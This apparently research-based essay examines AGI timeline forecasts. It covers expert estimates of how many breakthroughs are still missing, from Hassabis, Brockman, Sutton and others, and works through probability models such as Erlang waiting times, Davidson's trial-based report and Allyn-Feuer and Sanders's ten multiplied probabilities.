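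It is less clear how many of the solutions contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to known techniques. They regard three others, including the unit distance conjecture, as a watershed because mathematicians had written many papers about them. But even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed, and experts can take a long time to distinguish such a change from a significant new idea.

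Mathematics also suits AI systems unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, so a system can discard its failures without waiting for a person. Testing a new way to build AI, however, may require training a large model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important idea can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and some may even reduce performance at small scales before improving it at large ones. Producing ideas faster would then shorten the wait only if researchers also had enough computing power to test them.

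## Expert counts of missing insights and the forecasts built on them

Past discoveries give forecasters a rough rate of discovery at best. To estimate how many insights are still missing, forecasters mostly depend on the judgement of AI researchers. Some researchers think nothing is missing, some think one or two breakthroughs are, and others think the field needs a different approach. Their answers differ partly because they disagree about what would count as AGI.

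### Researchers who think current methods are enough

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described himself in 2026 as "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI has arrived. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he expects it within a couple of years, as a system that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. He argues that improvements in training build on each other, because a model that starts more capable makes fewer mistakes when it later learns by trial and error. He also said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%.

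Brockman gives a percentage rather than a count of insights. If researchers had found 70% to 80% of the necessary ideas in the 70 years since 1956, finding the rest at the same average rate would take another 18 to 30 years. Brockman expects it to take a couple of years, so he either thinks progress is now much faster or is measuring something other than ideas.

Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has suggested AGI could emerge by the end of the decade, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thinks it may come even sooner. Several slow insights are unlikely to arrive that soon. If insights arrive every five years on average, the chance of finding at least two within three years is 12%. Anyone confident of Amodei's timeline must therefore believe that very little is missing or that insights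 now come much faster.

Altman has also said he would bet that there is another architecture to find, one that improves on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that AGI requires such a breakthrough. In the words Marcus quotes, Altman doesn't say this. A new architecture could save an enormous amount of computing power without being necessary for AGI, and the same may be true of the transformer.

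### One or two breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives the clearest count. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs" (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would say it won't be.

His main reason is that today's models stop learning once their developers release them. They can look something up, but doing so doesn't change the underlying model. DeepMind's game-playing programs could keep building on what they had learned, but games are much simpler than the real world. Hassabis said nobody had yet solved the problem for large models. He also wants better memory, which would store only what matters, and better long-term planning. Models are also inconsistent. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like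 ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as saying that they can fail at elementary things when someone words a question slightly differently.

Hassabis's definition of AGI requires every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to come up with a theory like general relativity, as well as physical skills. A system could therefore do nearly all intellectual work before it met his definition.

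His dates moved a long way during 2026:

| When he spoke | His estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| February | 5 to 8 years | 2031 to 2034 |
| May | About 2030 | 2029 to 2031 |
| October | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

The May range comes from Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, which quotes Hassabis as saying 2030 "plus or minus a year". Marcus agrees with the January version and expects no AGI this decade. The October estimate comes from Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, in which Hassabis says he is "updating nearer and nearer".

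Only nine months separate the first estimate from the last, too little time to explain this shift. He didn't announce that anyone had found one of the missing breakthroughs, and the problems he listed in April were much the same as those in January and February. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of his growing confidence to the progress of AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks. It also notes that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously, so his public dates may not be pure forecasts.

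### Researchers who want a different approach

Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that scaling up large language models won't be enough for human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and thinks the field has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes both and describes two common explanations for why scaling might not be enough. Some researchers think the structure of language models prevents them from representing the world as people do, while others blame the way developers train them. Proposed alternatives include models that learn how the world behaves, pure reinforcement learning, and combinations of neural networks with explicit rules.

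Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximate picture of it needs constant updating. They want to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. One of the main obstacles is that networks tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones, which Sutton considers "totally curable" with an idea he already has.

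Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has another reason for doubt, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He thinks language models reason well from rules and from examples but can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He suggests giving a system a model of the world in which it could test what would have happened under different conditions. He still sees a role for language models in such a system, and Hassabis also thinks they will be a key component, whether or not they are the only one.

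Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, agrees that language models generalise poorly but thinks the cause is missing data. Most economically valuable skills hardly appear in existing datasets, and he expects AI companies to spend over $100 billion collecting what they need. If he is right, the date of general AI depends on funding and data collection, and a model of undiscovered ideas is of little use in predicting it. Ho now sells such data, so he has a stake in the answer, as do the heads of the large AI companies and the researchers who have founded companies to pursue alternatives.

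The claim that general AI needs a different approach is hard to turn into a count of missing insights, because the new approach might be a single insight or the first of a long series. If language models are a dead end, some of the ideas on existing lists of breakthroughs also stop counting as progress.

The sceptics' case would be stronger if scaling had stalled, but continued gains don't prove that no insights are missing, because a method can keep improving and still stop short of general AI. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon, and Hassabis says it still brings gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at first.

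### The AAAI survey

In a 2025 survey of 475 people, most of them academics, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The survey accompanied a March report on the future of the field by AAAI (2025), a scientific association for AI researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and had no proper memory for events. These are largely the problems Hassabis names, but the report also lists weak causal reasoning and a poor grasp of the physical world.

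The survey is useful evidence that many researchers think something is missing, but it doesn't show how much. Someone who thinks AGI needs one modest idea and someone who thinks the field must start again could both have answered "very unlikely". Respondents may also have disagreed about whether training reasoning models, which were new at the time, counted as scaling up a current approach.

The answers also predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. Only 19% of respondents worked for companies, so few of them could have seen unreleased systems. But academics have less to gain financially from predicting that AGI is near.

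### Turning the counts into chances

Suppose insights must come in order and each takes five years on average. This is the rate from the shortest count of recent breakthroughs, which includes only transformers and reasoning models. The Erlang formula then gives the chance of finding every missing insight in time:

| Insights missing | Average wait | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
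|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 years | 45% | 63% | 86% | 98% |
| Two | 10 years | 12% | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| Three | 15 years | 2% | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| Four | 20 years | 0.3% | 2% | 14% | 57% |

Hassabis's January statements fit this rate well. One or two breakthroughs would take five or ten years on average, and he expected AGI in five to ten years. His October estimate of two to three years doesn't fit. If one or two breakthroughs were still missing, they would have to arrive about two to five times as fast for the average wait to be that short. That might be realistic if AI is speeding up research as much as some people think. Alternatively, he may now believe that scaling is enough.

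The rate of discovery affects the forecast as much as the number of missing insights. Using the longer list's rate of seven breakthroughs in ten years raises the chance of finding four insights within ten years from 14% to 92%. At the slower rate, the chance rises only to 86% even if one insight is missing instead of four. By the longer list's looser standard, though, more than four insights may be missing.

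The table also assumes a fixed order, but nothing in the experts' lists requires one. Researchers can work on memory, planning, continual learning and consistency at the same time. If each problem needs its own insight and the searches run in parallel at the same rate, the chance of solving all four within ten years is 56% instead of 14%. One idea might also solve several problems, which is presumably why Hassabis lists about four problems but expects only one or two breakthroughs.

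### A real chance that nothing is missing

A forecaster who is sure that four insights are missing gives general AI a 2% chance of arriving within five years and 14% within ten. If they instead put a 25% probability on the view that no insight is missing and the remaining engineering would take less than five years, their forecast rises to 26% within five years and 36% within ten. That possibility accounts for nearly all of the five-year chance and 70% of the ten-year chance.

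A short-term forecast can therefore depend far more on the probability that no insights are missing than on whether the alternative is three missing insights or four. Assuming three instead of four raises the five-year chance only from 26% to 31%.

This forecaster should also lower their estimate sharply if five years pass, the engineering is complete and general AI still hasn't arrived, because they can then rule out the optimistic case. The chance they give general AI of arriving in the following five years is then 13%, half of what it was for the first five. This differs from the earlier result for a chain with a known number of steps, where the finish looks closer as time passes without success.

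The survey doesn't show that scaling has a 25% chance of success. About a quarter of respondents didn't call success unlikely, but the share of people who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. Respondents who chose "unlikely" may still have given scaling a 10% or 30% chance.

### A single success with an unknown chance

Published forecasts differ in how they treat the missing steps. Davidson's 2021 report starts by modeling general AI as a single success with an unknown chance. His versions with several required steps, described earlier, gave a somewhat higher chance of general AI by 2036.

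He had already allowed for AGI needing many separate achievements when he set the chance of success in the first year at only 1 in 300, so he didn't lower his forecast for the extra steps. Doing so would have counted the same difficulty twice.

What counts as a trial matters more. If each calendar year is a trial, Davidson's central inputs give a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The figure rises to 8% if trials are increases in the total work done by researchers, and to 15% if they are increases in computing power. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain many trials. He gave the three versions equal weight, added a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036.

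Davidson also describes how someone could defend a far lower estimate. They could assume a hundred independent achievements and a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, and adjust the difficulty so that the chance of AGI within 500 years stays the same as for a single success. AGI within the first century would then be almost impossible. He thinks it is reasonable to give this view some weight, but not to be confident in it.

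He calculated in advance how the forecast should change if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, partly because five of the sixteen years have gone. This looks very low next to the dates that company leaders gave in 2026. But the method doesn't take into account how good AI systems are, so its estimate would fall after each year without AGI even if the systems were improving rapidly. He intended it only as a starting point.

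Davidson's assumption about growth in researcher-years also looks outdated. His central case used 11% a year and his high case 16%, but staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Those companies are only part of the field, but if the whole field grew much faster than he assumed, his method would assign more trials to these years and give a higher chance of general AI.

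### Ten probabilities multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reach a far lower figure for a later date. They list ten events that must all happen by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones happen.

| Event | Chance, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
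| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots become available | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions don't derail progress (five events) | 38% for all five |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the events gives 0.4%. Only the first two events resemble insights, and the chance of both happening is 24%. If both were certain, the result would still be only 1.7%, so the forecast is mainly about costs, manufacturing and politics.

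The forecast is low partly because of how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define AGI. They require AI that performs nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at human cost or less, and is in use on a large scale. General AI needs neither robots nor mass production. Without those two requirements, their figures give 1.4%, which is still very low because they put only a 16% chance on running costs being low enough. The 16% assumes that AGI needs roughly as much computation as they attribute to the human brain, in most cases within a factor of 10,000.

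Someone who estimates the rate of each step can calculate the chance of finishing by any year, but a list of probabilities for 2043 gives no forecast for 2035 or 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made separate estimates for 2100. Some of their events aren't steps in a search. More time makes an invention more likely, but it also makes a war or a pandemic more likely.

Fixed-date chances can also leave out the time that earlier steps use up. Suppose two insights each take twenty years on average and the deadline is twenty years away. Each has a 63% chance of arriving in time if its search starts now, and multiplying these gives a 40% chance of having both. If the second search can begin only when the first ends, the chance of having both is 26%. The second insight's chance, given that the first arrives in time, is then 42% instead of 63%, because part of the twenty years has been used. One of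 the paper's authors acknowledged the problem in a discussion, noting that algorithms invented in 2038 would leave only about four years to train AI on nearly every human task.

Critics mostly worried about an error in the other direction. They objected that the events aren't separate hurdles, because success in one makes the others easier. AI that can do research, for example, would help design robots and chips. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above its average by requiring each number to be above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, but the correct answer is 1 in 2, because a high number can make up for a low one.

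Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this. They grant that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result, but say they estimated each one assuming the earlier events had happened. In that case, for example, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today, and they also expect more war and regulation.

Their arithmetic is correct if those conditional estimates are, but such estimates are very hard to make. The ten chances are typically about 58%, and ten chances of 58% multiply to 0.4%. Suppose instead that we are equally likely to live in an easy world, where each event has a 90% chance, or a hard one, where each has a 26% chance. The average for a single event is still 58%, but the chance of all ten is 17%. To reach 17%, a forecaster would have to raise the conditional chance from 58% for the first event to 76% for the second and about 90% for the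 last. Raising it too little at each step will make the result many times too low.

Progress up to late 2026 doesn't refute the forecast, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances that would fall short of their definition. But their 60% estimate for the algorithms now looks low, because AI systems carry out long tasks and have solved open problems in mathematics. Raising that estimate alone to 100% would increase the overall probability to only 0.7%.

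### Breakthroughs spread evenly over the century

A forecaster writing online in 2020 put 25% on reaching AGI by scaling and combining existing techniques, most likely around 2029. The other 75% covered the case in which AGI needs several fundamental breakthroughs. The forecaster treated the timing in that case as unpredictable, spreading 60 percentage points evenly over the years to 2100 and leaving 15 for later dates or never.

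The even spread is about 0.75 percentage points a year. Adding this to the 25% implies about a 42% chance of AGI by 2043, a hundred times the figure from multiplying the ten probabilities. Much of the difference comes from this forecast's definition of AGI, which requires only a single model that can see, talk, act and reason.

An even spread also doesn't match the forecaster's own description of the problem. As shown earlier, a single hard step that succeeds before a deadline is equally likely to do so at any time, but several hard steps in order are much more likely to finish late. If AGI needed three hard breakthroughs in order and all of them arrived by 2100, the chance that all three had arrived by 2036, a fifth of the way through the period, would be 0.8% instead of 20%. Readers also suggested that breakthroughs might become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones, or more frequent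 as the field grows.

The part about existing techniques has held up better. The forecaster divided it into three stages, each with a chance of success and an approximate median date: human-level language (3/4, 2023), vision (2/3, 2027) and the ability to act in the world (1/2, 2029). By late 2026 AI agents were already using tools and completing long tasks, so work on the third stage was well ahead of that schedule. If models have passed the first two stages, then by the forecaster's own numbers, the chance that existing techniques are enough rises from 25% to 50%. But that is the chance of meeting the 2020 definition, which a system could do without the continual learning that Hassabis and Sutton consider essential.
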